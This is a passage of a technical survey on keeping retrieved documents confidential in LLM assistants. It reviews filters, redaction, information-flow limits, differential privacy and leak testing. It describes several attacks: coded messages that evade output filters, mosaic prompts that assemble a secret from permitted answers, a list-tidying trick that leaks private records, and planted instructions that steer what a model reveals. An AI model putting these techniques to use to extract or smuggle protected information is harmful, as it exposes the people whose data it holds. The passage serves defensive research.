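4. By invariance, the filter must block p, which contradicts the first step.

For example, Bob could have agreed with the assistant that "the kitchen will be blue" means the quotation exceeds the budget. A filter that checks only that sentence can't distinguish the coded message from a statement about paint.

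The theorem depends on a very strict standard, which requires the filter to block p because someone might be able to decode it, even if nobody can. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches everything an ordinary reader would understand, and a firm could settle for that. Bob also could not specify the transformation in the second step without already knowing the secret text. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, a real attacker would need a general transformation that works on text they haven't seen, and the model would have to apply it without mistakes. Such mistakes are less likely if the model can use a tool to run code.

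A filter that also reads Bob's question might notice a request to disguise the answer. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but Glukhov and colleagues connect it to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If a question can contain a program for transforming the answer, no filter can always predict the program's effect without running it. Rice's theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. For real computers the problem is finite but still hard, as decades of work on detecting malware have shown. Glukhov and colleagues also leave out filters that examine the model's internal calculations, though they doubt that such filters could offer guarantees.

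### Answers that reveal a secret together

A filter can assess each answer correctly and still leak protected information if it checks the answers separately. Suppose it blocks any answer from which a reader could work out the price to within £50,000. Bob, who knows that the budget is £400,000, asks three questions in separate conversations. Each answer could pass the filter even if he can combine them to work out the price to within £50,000.

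| Bob's question | Answer | What this answer alone tells him about the price |
|---|---|---|
| Does the budget cover the contractor? | No | Above £400,000 |
| Would 10% more cover it? | No | Above £440,000 |
| Would 15% more cover it? | Yes | At most £460,000 |

Each answer passes the filter, but together they reveal that the price is between £440,000 and £460,000. Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of attack a mosaic prompt. The user asks for permitted pieces in separate contexts and combines them outside the system, where no filter can check the result.

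Even if a filter permits only two different outputs, counting a refusal as one of them, a user who can make the choice between them depend on a secret learns one bit per question. By repeating the process, the user can recover the whole secret. Only a filter that always gives the same reply is safe against such a user, but it makes the system useless.

Mosaic prompts work only if the user knows which questions will produce the pieces and how the pieces fit together. A model allowed to output every letter of the alphabet doesn't thereby reveal a secret, because anyone who knew how to arrange the letters would already know it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say that the risk needs assessing case by case. Prices are easy to extract because anyone can narrow down a number by comparisons, but the reasons in Alice's notes (D3) would be harder to work out through yes-or-no questions.

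Glukhov and colleagues developed the point in a later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), where they criticise the usual practice of testing whether a model can be tricked into giving a forbidden answer. Because pieces of knowledge depend on one another, a model that resists every trick may still give permitted answers from which a reader can infer the forbidden one. They conclude that tests should measure what an attacker can infer from the responses, and that any adequate defence will make the model less useful to honest users.

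A filter with Bob's full history could refuse his third question, although he might learn something from the refusal. The history would not help if Bob and a colleague split the questions between them and shared the answers. Glukhov and colleagues expect filters that consider several inputs and outputs to remain vulnerable to mosaic prompts.

They do describe one kind of filter that avoids the problem by accepting only approved inputs and returning only approved outputs. The provider could then, in principle, check every combination in advance, but there may be far too many, and the model becomes little more than a lookup table. For most uses, they recommend ordinary access control around the model. A designer can also accept that answers leak something and quantify how much, which requires a different kind of proof.

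### Blocking copied text

The theorem does not apply to checks on form because they guarantee less. Liu and colleagues tested one such check in the 192-document store they also used to study labelling errors. Half the documents came from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers. For each document, people wrote three questions about its facts, and the attacker never saw these questions. The retriever always supplied the three best-matching documents. The main tests used Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B, with Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B as additional models.

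Their output guard first standardises the text, then removes from each answer any run of eight words that also appears in a protected document. When an attacker had the model put separators into the copied text, a guard without the standardising step missed 95.7% of the copying on Qwen3-8B and all of it on Phi-4-14B, while the guard with that step missed none. This is a modest practical case of the theorem's argument, in which a filter fails against a transformation that isn't on its list and works once someone adds it.

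The researchers then simulated an attacker who could ask three questions, choosing each one after seeing the previous reply. The test covered 40 retrieved documents that users were not allowed to quote. The table gives percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The copying column counts runs of at least 20 tokens, including text the attacker had to decode.

| Controls | Copying, Qwen3-8B | Hidden facts recovered, Qwen3-8B | Hidden facts recovered, Qwen2.5-3B |
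|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 (57.5–85.0) | 60.0 (45.8–73.3) | 40.8 (27.5–54.2) |
| Output guard | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 48.3 (36.7–60.8) | 31.7 (20.8–41.7) |
| Guard and summary prompt | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 39.2 (27.5–50.8) | 14.2 (6.7–22.5) |
| Guard and permission filter | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 22.5 (13.3–31.7) | 18.3 (10.8–26.7) |
| All three | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 27.5 (16.6–39.2) | 17.5 (10.0–25.8) |

The guard eliminated long copied passages by design, because it removes every run of eight copied words. The attacker still recovered nearly half the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, and the intervals with and without the guard overlap so much that its effect on fact recovery is uncertain. The guard barely affected ordinary answers, whose score fell from 0.349 to 0.346 on Qwen3-8B.

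With the guard on, the attacker recovered only 3.3% of the facts from Qwen3-8B after one question and 5.0% after two, but the share jumped after the third. A test that stopped after two questions would have made the guard look effective at protecting facts. The sudden jump suggests that the attacker found a better question rather than just assembling the facts piece by piece.

In another test, an attacker split a passage across answers by requesting it in four parts. The guard missed 2.6% of the copying on Qwen3-8B and 7.7% on Phi-4-14B. A version that checked all the answers in a session together missed none.

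The summary prompt tells the model to answer briefly in its own words. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from it in the one comparison they had planned in advance, where it changed the recovery of hidden facts on Qwen3-8B by −0.4 percentage points (−8.3 to 7.5). However, they measured recovery by checking for exact answers, which detected only about half of the cases in which human raters thought some content had been recovered. The prompt might have had an effect that this measure missed.

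With the permission filter on as well, the attacker still recovered 22.5% of the facts. The policy let users ask about some documents they were not allowed to quote, so this result doesn't show that the filter failed. Some of the facts may also have come from the model's training, especially those in Wikipedia articles. With only the guard on and Qwen3-8B as the model, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles and 24.4% of those in the scientific papers.

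The guard did better in a human evaluation on one model, Qwen3-8B. Using a separate set of attacks, raters found substantial recovery of the source's content in none of 18 answers with the guard, compared with six of 18 without it. For Phi-4-14B, the guard reduced the share of such answers from 66.7% to 38.9%. The raters looked for a large part of a document, whereas the 48.3% counts individual facts. The guard may therefore stop an attacker from rebuilding a document while letting many of its facts through. That would give D4 little protection, since the price is a single fact.

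### Leaks without an attacker

A model can reveal something about its context even when nobody is trying to extract it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories, each written with a different secret word, and had to match a given secret word to its story. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

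None of the stories contained its secret word, but the word often affected the setting and imagery. When the secret was "lighthouse", one model wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to check a great lens. The second column of the table shows how often the guesser was right, and the third shows the same test after the researchers told the writer to avoid every theme associated with the word. The last column shows a harder test, in which the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the exact word.

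| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid its themes | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

A score well below 50% also reveals the secret, because reversing the guesser's answers would make most of them right. Models that tried to avoid a word wrote conspicuously about something else. When told to hide "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off at over 90 miles an hour. Avoidance did make the exact word much harder to name, with two successes in 210 attempts across the seven models, compared with 45 before.

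The researchers found several cases with little or no leakage:

- **Short jokes.** Scores ranged from 46% to 55%. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, which left the secret nothing to influence.
- **Five-paragraph essays.** Only Llama 4 leaked clearly, at 71.4%, apparently through its choice of topic.
- **Small models.** Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion model scored 84%. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion model scored 59% and the two larger ones 83% to 84%.

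Telling models to think about a different word helped some of them. With this decoy, the score for Llama 4's real secret fell to 51%, and the decoy leaked instead.

The 420 comparisons per model are weaker evidence than they appear, because they seem to come from only 15 stories. Fifteen stories form 105 pairs, and testing each pair with either word and in either order gives exactly 420 comparisons. These comparisons are therefore not independent, and the reported significance levels are probably too confident. But the effect also appeared with two other sets of words, and other models could detect it in most of the stories. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose stories two other models matched at rates of 43% and 50%.

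A guesser given the candidate word also has a much easier task than Bob, who would have to think of the right possibility himself. An assistant answering a factual question has fewer free choices than a novelist, so its answers may resemble the essays more closely. The results apply more directly to open-ended work. If Alice's notes on cancelling the project are in the context when the assistant drafts a staff newsletter, the draft might contain repeated references to endings or an odd emphasis on the future. An output filter that checks for facts from D3 would find none, even though the pipeline had violated noninterference.

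### Redacting before the model answers

A redactor can prevent this kind of influence from any text it removes. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a four-step pipeline that redacts retrieved text according to plain-language rules, such as "hide the names of patients".

1. During indexing, the system attaches each rule to the chunks most similar to it in meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the best chunks and selects the highest-ranked rules attached to them.
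3. A redaction model applies the rules to the chunks without seeing the question. It either replaces sensitive phrases with placeholders or rewrites the text.
4. The answering model receives the question and the redacted text.

The answering model receives only the redacted text of the retrieved chunks, so the protection depends on the quality of the redaction rather than on whether the model follows instructions.

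Al Masoud and colleagues compared this with a single prompt that contains the rules, the original text and the question. They used 20 synthetic articles and two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeys. The completeness score measures how much of the permitted information the answer includes.

| Method | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, prompt injection | Completeness, ordinary question |
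|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Placeholders | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

With placeholders, an injected instruction to output the whole context lowered the privacy score only slightly, because placeholders had already replaced most of the sensitive phrases. But even without an attack, the answers broke about 17% of the relevant rules. The real rate may be higher, because the test counted a rule as broken only if the answer contained a listed telltale word, such as a doctor's name, and would have missed an answer that identified the doctor by description.

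The redactor can fail if the system doesn't select the rule about prices for D4, because the redaction model then never applies it. Even with the rule, the model might replace £450,000 but keep a sentence saying that the price is an eighth above the budget. The design also assumes that nobody has planted instructions in the documents, because the redaction model reads them and might follow the instructions. The researchers expect the benefits to carry over to larger models but did not test any.

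They also didn't test attackers who ask several questions or already know something about the documents. Their example is a police database with a rule to hide the names of people who committed minor offences. If an attacker knows that the database contains only one John Doe and asks what he did, the answer "a man did not pay for his parking spot" hides his name as intended but probably still identifies him, because the question had already picked out his record.

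### Keeping the question from the answering model

Al Masoud and colleagues propose a general principle that no single prompt should contain both unfiltered data and unfiltered user input if the answer will go to someone untrusted. Their system removes the sensitive data, but a designer can remove the user's input instead, as *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) does. Its first component reads the question and picks out relevant passages from the retrieved documents. A second model turns those passages into an answer without seeing the question.

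This makes it much harder for Bob to use the capability that Glukhov and colleagues' theorem assumes. He can't tell the second model to disguise its output, because nothing he types reaches it directly. Cherubin and Paverd designed the system to resist jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and hijacking, where a user gets it to do an unrelated task. They tested it against attackers who adapt to the defence, proved theorems about it and checked the proofs in Lean. In some settings the system also answered more accurately than ordinary retrieval pipelines.

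Confidentiality between readers is a separate goal, which this design does not meet. If Bob asks what the contractor charges, a first component that works correctly will select the price from D4, and the second model will report it. Bob's question also still determines which passages the second model receives, so he can learn from the selection, as he can from search results. Keeping D4 from Bob requires a permission filter before the first component or a redactor between the two. An instruction planted in a document could also reach the second model if the first component selected the passage containing it.

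### Showing the checker the source records

Filtering output is easier when the filter is given the protected content to look for. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that hold private records and deal with outsiders. Ordinary code tracks which protected records the assistant has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the code sends those records and the proposed text to a separate language model, which replies with a single word to allow or block the text. This model never sees the conversation, so an outsider can't argue with it directly.

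The researchers built this after finding three ways around defences that rely on the assistant's own judgement. An attacker can present the disclosure as a contribution to a shared document, or ask for it through a different channel from the one where the assistant writes it. In the most effective attack, the attacker asks the assistant to tidy a list of true and false entries about someone. By deleting the false entries, the assistant reveals which are true without writing any sensitive words, much as Bob learns from whether an email arrives.

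Shim and colleagues tested the attacks in 105 scenarios, running each one three times. The table compares FlowSeal with a detailed prompt that requires the assistant to verify identity and get consent before sharing.

| Attack | Private items leaked, consent prompt | Private items leaked, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Tidying a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

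FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent prompt. But in a test where the owner would have agreed to release the records, FlowSeal shared them in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 87% for the other defences, mainly because its assistant asked for consent less often.

The paper proves that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly approves it. This follows almost directly from the design, because if the code tracks the records correctly and intercepts every write, protected content can reach an unauthorised recipient only through the checker. The theorem doesn't limit how often the checker is wrong.

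In an experiment with the checker removed, 24.9% of private items leaked in the shared-document attack when the code approved every text that would have gone to the checker. When the code blocked all those texts, 1.3% leaked, but the assistant completed none of the ordinary tasks. FlowSeal therefore depends on the checker, its only component without a guarantee, to keep leakage low while remaining useful.

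The checker still has the problem that Glukhov and colleagues identified, even though it can see the source records. If Bob and the assistant have agreed that a blue kitchen means a high price, the checker could compare the sentence with every word of D4 and find no connection. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrases sometimes get past the checker, and that it sometimes blocks harmless text that merely names a record. They also suggest that an attacker could split a fact across several innocent-looking messages, but they did not test this.

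FlowSeal's threat model excludes prompt injection on the grounds that recent models resist it better and other tools can filter it. That is a large omission for a retrieval pipeline whose store contains documents from outsiders. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying attack leaked 34.7% of private items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word in the assistant's output, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks.

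## Limiting how much an answer can reveal

Bob needs to know whether the project can afford the contractor, but an honest answer depends on the quotation (D4), which he isn't allowed to read. Alice may decide to tell him anyway, which is a declassification. Filtering the released text would require judging what it means. A designer can avoid this by limiting how many different answers the system can give, or how much any one document can change the probability of an answer.

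### Counting the possible answers

Quantitative information flow measures leaks in bits. Suppose Bob will see one of n possible outputs, and let p(x) be the probability he assigns beforehand to each possible secret x. His best guess is right with probability max p(x). Once he has seen the output y, his chance of guessing correctly, averaged over all outputs, is

Σ_y max_x (p(x) · Pr[y | x]) ≤ n · max_x p(x),

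because none of the n terms can exceed max p(x). The output therefore multiplies his chance by at most n, and the leak is at most log₂ n bits. This holds for any model, including one that follows an attacker's instructions.

| What Bob receives | Number of possible outputs | Maximum leak |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One choice from a list of 20 | 20 | about 4.3 bits |
| 40 yes-or-no answers | about 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
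| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 3,300 bits |

The limit for free text is too high to be useful. A normal answer of 200 tokens carries far less than 3,300 bits, because most sequences of that length are gibberish. But 200 tokens are still enough to copy a paragraph of D4 word for word.

A few bits can be the whole secret. Whether anyone has discussed cancelling the project is one bit, and it may be all that Alice wants to hide. If Bob knows that the contractor quotes in multiples of £50,000 up to £1 million, one choice from a list of 20 gives him the exact price.

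The count must include everything Bob can observe. If the assistant can also refuse, a yes-or-no question has three outcomes and can leak about 1.6 bits. Differences in response time add more.

### Typed outputs in FIDES

FIDES can limit a model's output to a fixed set of values. When the main model queries the isolated model about hidden documents, it also specifies the form of the reply, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software that runs the isolated model then uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break this form.

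Costa and colleagues add the reply's type to its label. They rank types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no values lowest, then lists, then free text. In Alice's case, the isolated model reads the budget (D2) and D4 and returns "no". The reply's label lists Alice as the only reader and yes-or-no as the type. A policy can make an exception for yes-or-no replies and let the assistant send this one to Bob, while still blocking a free-text summary that is also restricted to Alice.

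The type doesn't track how many replies have been sent. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the higher type, so combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. An assistant could send Bob 40 such replies, each of which satisfies the policy. To limit the total revealed, an operator has to keep a separate count for each secret that includes replies to anyone who might share answers with Bob.

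### Stopping an attacker from choosing the question

Limiting an answer to one bit doesn't control which bit the system releases. Suppose Bob can edit the budget and adds a line telling any model that reads it to answer "no" if the quotation contains a penalty clause. Alice thinks she is telling him whether the price is affordable, but he learns whether the quotation contains the clause instead.

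Robust declassification rules this out. It requires that someone who can change untrusted inputs learns no more about the secret than someone who only watches. In one version, if any two possible secrets produce the same released output with one text that the attacker might plant, they must also produce the same output as each other with any other such text. Bob's edit fails this test. Before the edit, a quotation of £350,000 produced "yes" with or without a penalty clause. With his added line, it produces "yes" without the clause and "no" with it.

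Costa and colleagues describe a policy of this kind. It blocks a consequential tool call if anything untrusted influenced the call or its arguments, but it does not check who may read the text. They assume that any release beyond the permitted readers is intentional, because the policy allows it only in a trusted context. If the firm marks the budget as untrusted because Bob can edit it, the policy blocks the reply based on the budget.

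FIDES can also relax the rule on trust for low-capacity types, because a yes-or-no answer gives untrusted text only one bit of influence. A policy that relaxes both rules for the same reply would let Bob choose what the assistant tells him, limited only by the number of bits allowed in the reply.

### A bound on each document's influence

The limit in bits is an average over outputs, so a single output can still reveal the whole secret. Suppose Bob considers 1,000 prices equally likely and asks whether the price is £450,000. If the answer is yes, he knows the price for certain, but averaged over both answers, his chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, as a one-bit limit allows.

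Differential privacy instead bounds the change in the probability of every output. Let D and D′ be two neighbouring stores, meaning that they differ in one document. A randomised pipeline f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of outputs,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, adding or removing a document can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1.

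When ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal, which implies noninterference. Suppose neighbouring stores differ in one document that the audience U may not read. Adding or removing hidden documents one at a time can turn any store into any other with the same permitted documents D_U. No step changes the probability of any output, so the two stores give the same distribution. The argument assumes that the labels are correct and that f includes everything the audience sees. Wutschitz and colleagues likewise treat the two properties as equivalent, assuming that users may read the data they contribute.

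Most differentially private retrieval methods don't use reader labels and protect every document from everyone. With ε and δ at zero, the answer could not depend on the store. Such a method needs a positive ε to be useful, so it replaces noninterference with a limit on how much each document can affect the answer. Wutschitz and colleagues note that once an operator has accepted a particular ε, differentially private training can count as a declassification, so more people may use the trained model than may read its training data. The same reasoning applies to answers from differentially private retrieval.

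### What epsilon means

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular document is in the store. By Bayes' rule, if δ is zero, an answer can multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can rise | Highest probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% |

With ε = 10, the definition allows an answer that leaves Bob almost certain. Wutschitz and colleagues say that in theory only values up to 1 could count as meaningful protection, although values up to 10 have stopped particular attacks in practice. The table gives the worst case the definition permits, and a real attacker may learn much less.

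A positive δ permits rare failures of any size. For example, a system that published each record in full with probability 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001. Given 200,000 patient records, it would publish about 20 in full.

The guarantee also weakens when several documents contain the same fact. If k documents mention the contractor's price, removing the price from the store means changing all k, and each change can contribute a factor of e^ε, so the total bound is e^(kε). With ε = 1, three documents would let Bob's probability rise from 0.1% to 2%, and ten would let it rise to 96%. An operator can delete exact copies, but Wutschitz and colleagues point out that deduplication is imperfect and that people who work together often write about the same things; the operator may not know which of them do.

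### Voting on each word

In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) present DPSparseVoteRAG, a method that limits each document's influence by giving it one vote. They assume that each document comes from a different person and that the model was not trained on the stored documents.

1. The retriever finds the most relevant documents, and the system divides them at random into m groups that don't overlap.
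2. For the next token, the system runs the model once for each group. Each run sees the question, the answer so far and its own group's documents, and votes for a token.
3. The model also proposes a token without seeing any documents.
4. The system counts the votes for that token and adds random noise. If the count exceeds a threshold, itself slightly random and set at about half the votes, the system uses the token.
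5. Otherwise, it picks a popular token from the votes, again with random noise, and deducts a fixed amount from the answer's privacy budget.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the answer is complete or the budget runs out.

Changing one document changes at most one group, and therefore at most one vote. The noise is large enough to make one vote's effect hard to detect. If a relevant document is removed from the store, another takes its place, so the retrieved set still differs by only one document. Because the division into groups is random, the change in ranking has no further effect.

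The fourth step avoids using the privacy budget on words the model could have written without the documents. In the simplest accounting, privacy losses add up, so a budget of ε = 10 covers only five tokens at ε = 2 each. Koga and colleagues give the example of a question about what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is. A version that uses budget on every token stops after "The Great Gatsby is a", one word before "novel". The full method can take the title from the question without using any budget, which leaves enough for "novel".

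The table gives the best accuracy of each version on 100 trivia questions, using the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. An answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer.

| Total ε for one question | Paying for every token | Paying only when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 51% | 60% |
| 40 | 51% | 61% |

Across models and datasets, the full method mostly beat the same model without retrieval once ε reached 10. In a test on patient-doctor conversations, an attack designed to detect whether a given conversation was in the store did no better than chance at ε = 10.

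*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested DPSparseVoteRAG with GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron. Perplexity, for which lower is better, was 3.31 without retrieval and 2.87 with unprotected retrieval. With DPSparseVoteRAG, it was 42.17 at ε = 1, 4.22 at ε = 5 and 2.96 at ε = 10. So here too the method helped at ε = 10 but was worse than no retrieval at the two smaller values.

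Koga and colleagues excluded questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents, because when there are only a few, changing one would affect the answer too much for the method to work well. This makes the method unsuitable for many of a firm's questions. If only D4 contains the contractor's price, only one of the 30 votes will be for the right figure, and that figure will almost always lose. The definition requires this, because the answer must be nearly as likely without D4. The method suits questions that many records help to answer, such as which treatment usually works for a condition.

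A firm could combine voting with reader labels by giving every voter all the documents Bob may read and dividing the documents hidden from him among the voters. Bob's own documents could then influence his answer without limit, while each hidden document could affect only one vote. Running the model 30 to 50 times for each token would still take a lot of compute.

### A budget for each document

The guarantee above covers one question. If 100 questions are each answered with ε = 10, simple addition gives a total of 1,000, which is no useful protection. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the total by counting each question's privacy loss only against the documents it retrieves. Its basic method, MURAG, gives every document its own privacy budget.

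1. For each question, the system selects documents whose relevance score is above a fixed threshold and whose remaining budget can pay for the question.
2. It answers from the most relevant of these, using a version of the voting method with δ = 0.
3. It charges every selected document the cost of the question, including any that did not make it into the vote.
4. When a document's budget is too low to pay again, the system stops using it.

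The total ε then equals one document's starting budget, however many questions people ask. The proof relies on the fact that a document's score doesn't depend on the other documents, so adding or removing one document doesn't change which others use up their budget.

A fixed threshold can select too many documents for one question and too few for another. A second method, MURAG-ADA, sets a threshold for each question. It divides the scores into bands and counts the documents in each, starting with the highest band and adding noise to each count, until it has enough. This step uses privacy budget only for documents in the bands it counts.

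In the main tests, each document's privacy budget covered only one question. With a total ε of 10, both methods answered 100 independent questions and in most cases did better than the same model without retrieval. The earlier voting method, applied to each question separately, needed a total ε above 1,000 for comparable accuracy. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the store was Wikipedia, with about 20 million documents. Most documents were relevant to only one or two of the questions, which is the ideal case for per-document accounting.

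Related questions often need the same documents, but each document can be used for only a limited number of questions. On 400 questions arranged in linked sequences, only 17.6% of the documents that MURAG selected were among the 50 most relevant to the question. MURAG-ADA raised this to 40.7%. Allowing each document to be used for five questions improved the answers but multiplied the total ε by five.

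Wu and colleagues also tried two other ways to answer more questions within the same privacy budget. In the first, they searched a random sample of the store for each question, which strengthens the privacy guarantee but loses most of the relevant documents. With 50 relevant documents and a 10% sample, only about five remain. In the second, they created an artificial, differentially private copy of the store, which can answer any number of questions without using more of the budget. In many tests, the copy was less useful than no retrieval even at ε = 200, probably because it reproduced the general style of the documents but not their facts.

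A document's budget also limits repeated attacks. Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who asked 30 questions about a patient conversation to find out whether it was in the store. The attack's AUC, where 0.5 is chance, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.5 at ε = 10. Each conversation could contribute to only one answer, so most of the 30 answers did not use it.

An honest user who repeats a question has the same problem, because the first answer may use up the relevant documents' privacy budgets. The system can save that answer and reuse it as a source without using more of the budgets, since processing a private result again reveals nothing more about the documents. But a different question about the same documents would still get a worse answer. In a firm where everyone asks about the same project, the important documents might be unavailable after the first morning. Restoring the budgets each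 month would help, but a monthly ε of 10 adds up to 120 over a year.

Shared budgets also let one user's questions affect another's answers. If Alice asks about cancelling the project and uses up the budget for documents on that subject, Bob may get an unusually poor answer to a similar question and suspect that someone has already asked. The proof doesn't rule out this leak because it covers the documents and not the questions. Giving each user a separate budget would prevent it, but the privacy losses would add up again if users shared their answers.

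### Other places to add noise

Several methods apply differential privacy at other points in the pipeline:

- **Before the search.** Yao and Li, in *Differentially Private Retrieval Augmented Generation with Random Projection*, randomly map the store to vectors with fewer dimensions and report a bound of ε = 5.
- **In the prompt.** *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the model privately selected keywords.
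- **During generation.** Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, add noise to the model's scores for possible next tokens, concentrating on those with a high risk of leaking something. Liu and colleagues report that the text deteriorated severely when ε was between 0.01 and 0.05.
- **Throughout the pipeline.** Cai, He and colleagues (2026), in *DP2-RAG*, aim to protect users' questions as well as the stored documents.

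Liu and colleagues note that the meaning of ε in these systems depends on what counts as one protected unit, how the system adds up privacy losses and how many questions the ε covers. An ε of 10 for one answer is a much weaker guarantee than a total ε of 10 across all the answers a document will ever contribute to.

### A proof that doesn't match the system

A claim of differential privacy also depends on whether the proof describes the program that runs. *VAGUE-Gate* (Hemmat, Moqadas and colleagues, 2025) describes a redactor that makes retrieved text vaguer before the answering model reads it. The paper claims the redactor satisfies ε-local differential privacy, which here means that changing one fact in a passage changes the probability of any redacted version by a factor of at most e^ε. The proof assumes the redactor keeps each fact with probability ε and otherwise drops it.

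The rule keeps each fact with probability ε, which does not satisfy the definition for any ε above zero. If one passage contains the contractor's price and a neighbouring passage doesn't, then at ε = 0.3 the price survives redaction of the first with probability 0.3 but can't appear in the redacted version of the second. The definition requires 0.3 ≤ e^0.3 × 0, which is false. The rule satisfies the weaker definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.3, but these values allow a 30% chance of releasing the price exactly. At the paper's setting of ε = 1, the rule keeps every fact.

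The published algorithm puts ε in a prompt and has a language model rewrite the passage with a matching degree of vagueness, rather than dropping facts at random. The model runs at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make the output deterministic. Later steps paraphrase the result with more randomness, but paraphrasing can only preserve a guarantee that the first step already provides.

The measurements also suggest that ε doesn't control the leak as the proof assumes. Under the random rule, the redactor would keep 10% of facts at ε = 0.1 and all of them at ε = 1. With GPT-4o-mini, the measured leak rate rose only from 0.597 to 0.651, though the measure probably counts some harmless shared words, which would reduce the difference. With DeepSeek-V3, the rate fell from 0.568 to 0.356 as ε increased.

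VAGUE-Gate may still be useful as a redactor. Hemmat and colleagues report that at ε = 0.3 it reduced word-level leakage by 70% while keeping 91% of the faithfulness of ordinary retrieval. But in one of their examples, the redactor changed an instruction to respond "within 30 minutes" to "within roughly half an hour".

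## Testing a pipeline for leaks

A correct proof of noninterference doesn't cover a deployment that breaks its premises, for example by sharing a cache between users. To test a running pipeline for noninterference, a tester can build two stores that agree on everything the test user may read and differ only in the rest, run the same questions against both, and look for differences in the results. A clean result covers only the stores and questions tested, but one difference that chance can't explain shows that the pipeline breaks its policy.

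### Building the two stores

Suppose Bob is the test user. Both stores contain the project description (D1) and the budget (D2), and the first also contains Alice's notes on cancelling the project (D3) and the contractor's quotation (D4). The tester can build the second store in three ways, which expose different leaks:

- **Leave out the hidden documents.** Any difference then shows that Bob can detect their existence.
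- **Change their text but keep their number and length.** This suits a firm whose policy lets Bob know which files exist but not what they contain.
- **Add many hidden documents on the subject of the question.** If the pipeline filters after ranking, these are likely to crowd out documents Bob may read.

The tester should build each store from scratch, with the same settings and random seed, because deleting D3 from a copy of the first store could leave traces in the index. The documents should be synthetic because the test's logs will contain their full text.

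Two extra runs make the results easier to interpret. Comparing the first store with an identical copy shows how much the pipeline's output varies when the data stays the same. Turning off the permission filter should make the test fail clearly. If it doesn't, the test can't detect leaks, and passing it is not evidence that the pipeline is secure.

The tester also needs a list, from a source other than the pipeline, of what Bob should be able to read. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, shows people only data they already have permission to view. But many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and old group memberships. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells software for policing AI agents, told John that his firm has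 seen many agents reveal information to employees who should not have seen it.

A test based on existing permissions would miss errors in those permissions. If someone has shared D3 with the whole firm by mistake, the tester would put it in both stores as a document Bob may read, and the pipeline would pass. The tester can catch this mistake before the test by asking document owners who should have access to a sample of their files and comparing their answers with the system's permissions.

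### Comparing contexts before answers

The tester should record the complete text the pipeline sends in every model call, including calls that rewrite the question, reorder results or summarise the conversation. The tester should then compare the records from the two stores character by character.

Answers are harder to compare because they vary even when the context doesn't. Turning off the model's random choice of words may not prevent this, because servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. These differences occasionally change which word the model rates most likely, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

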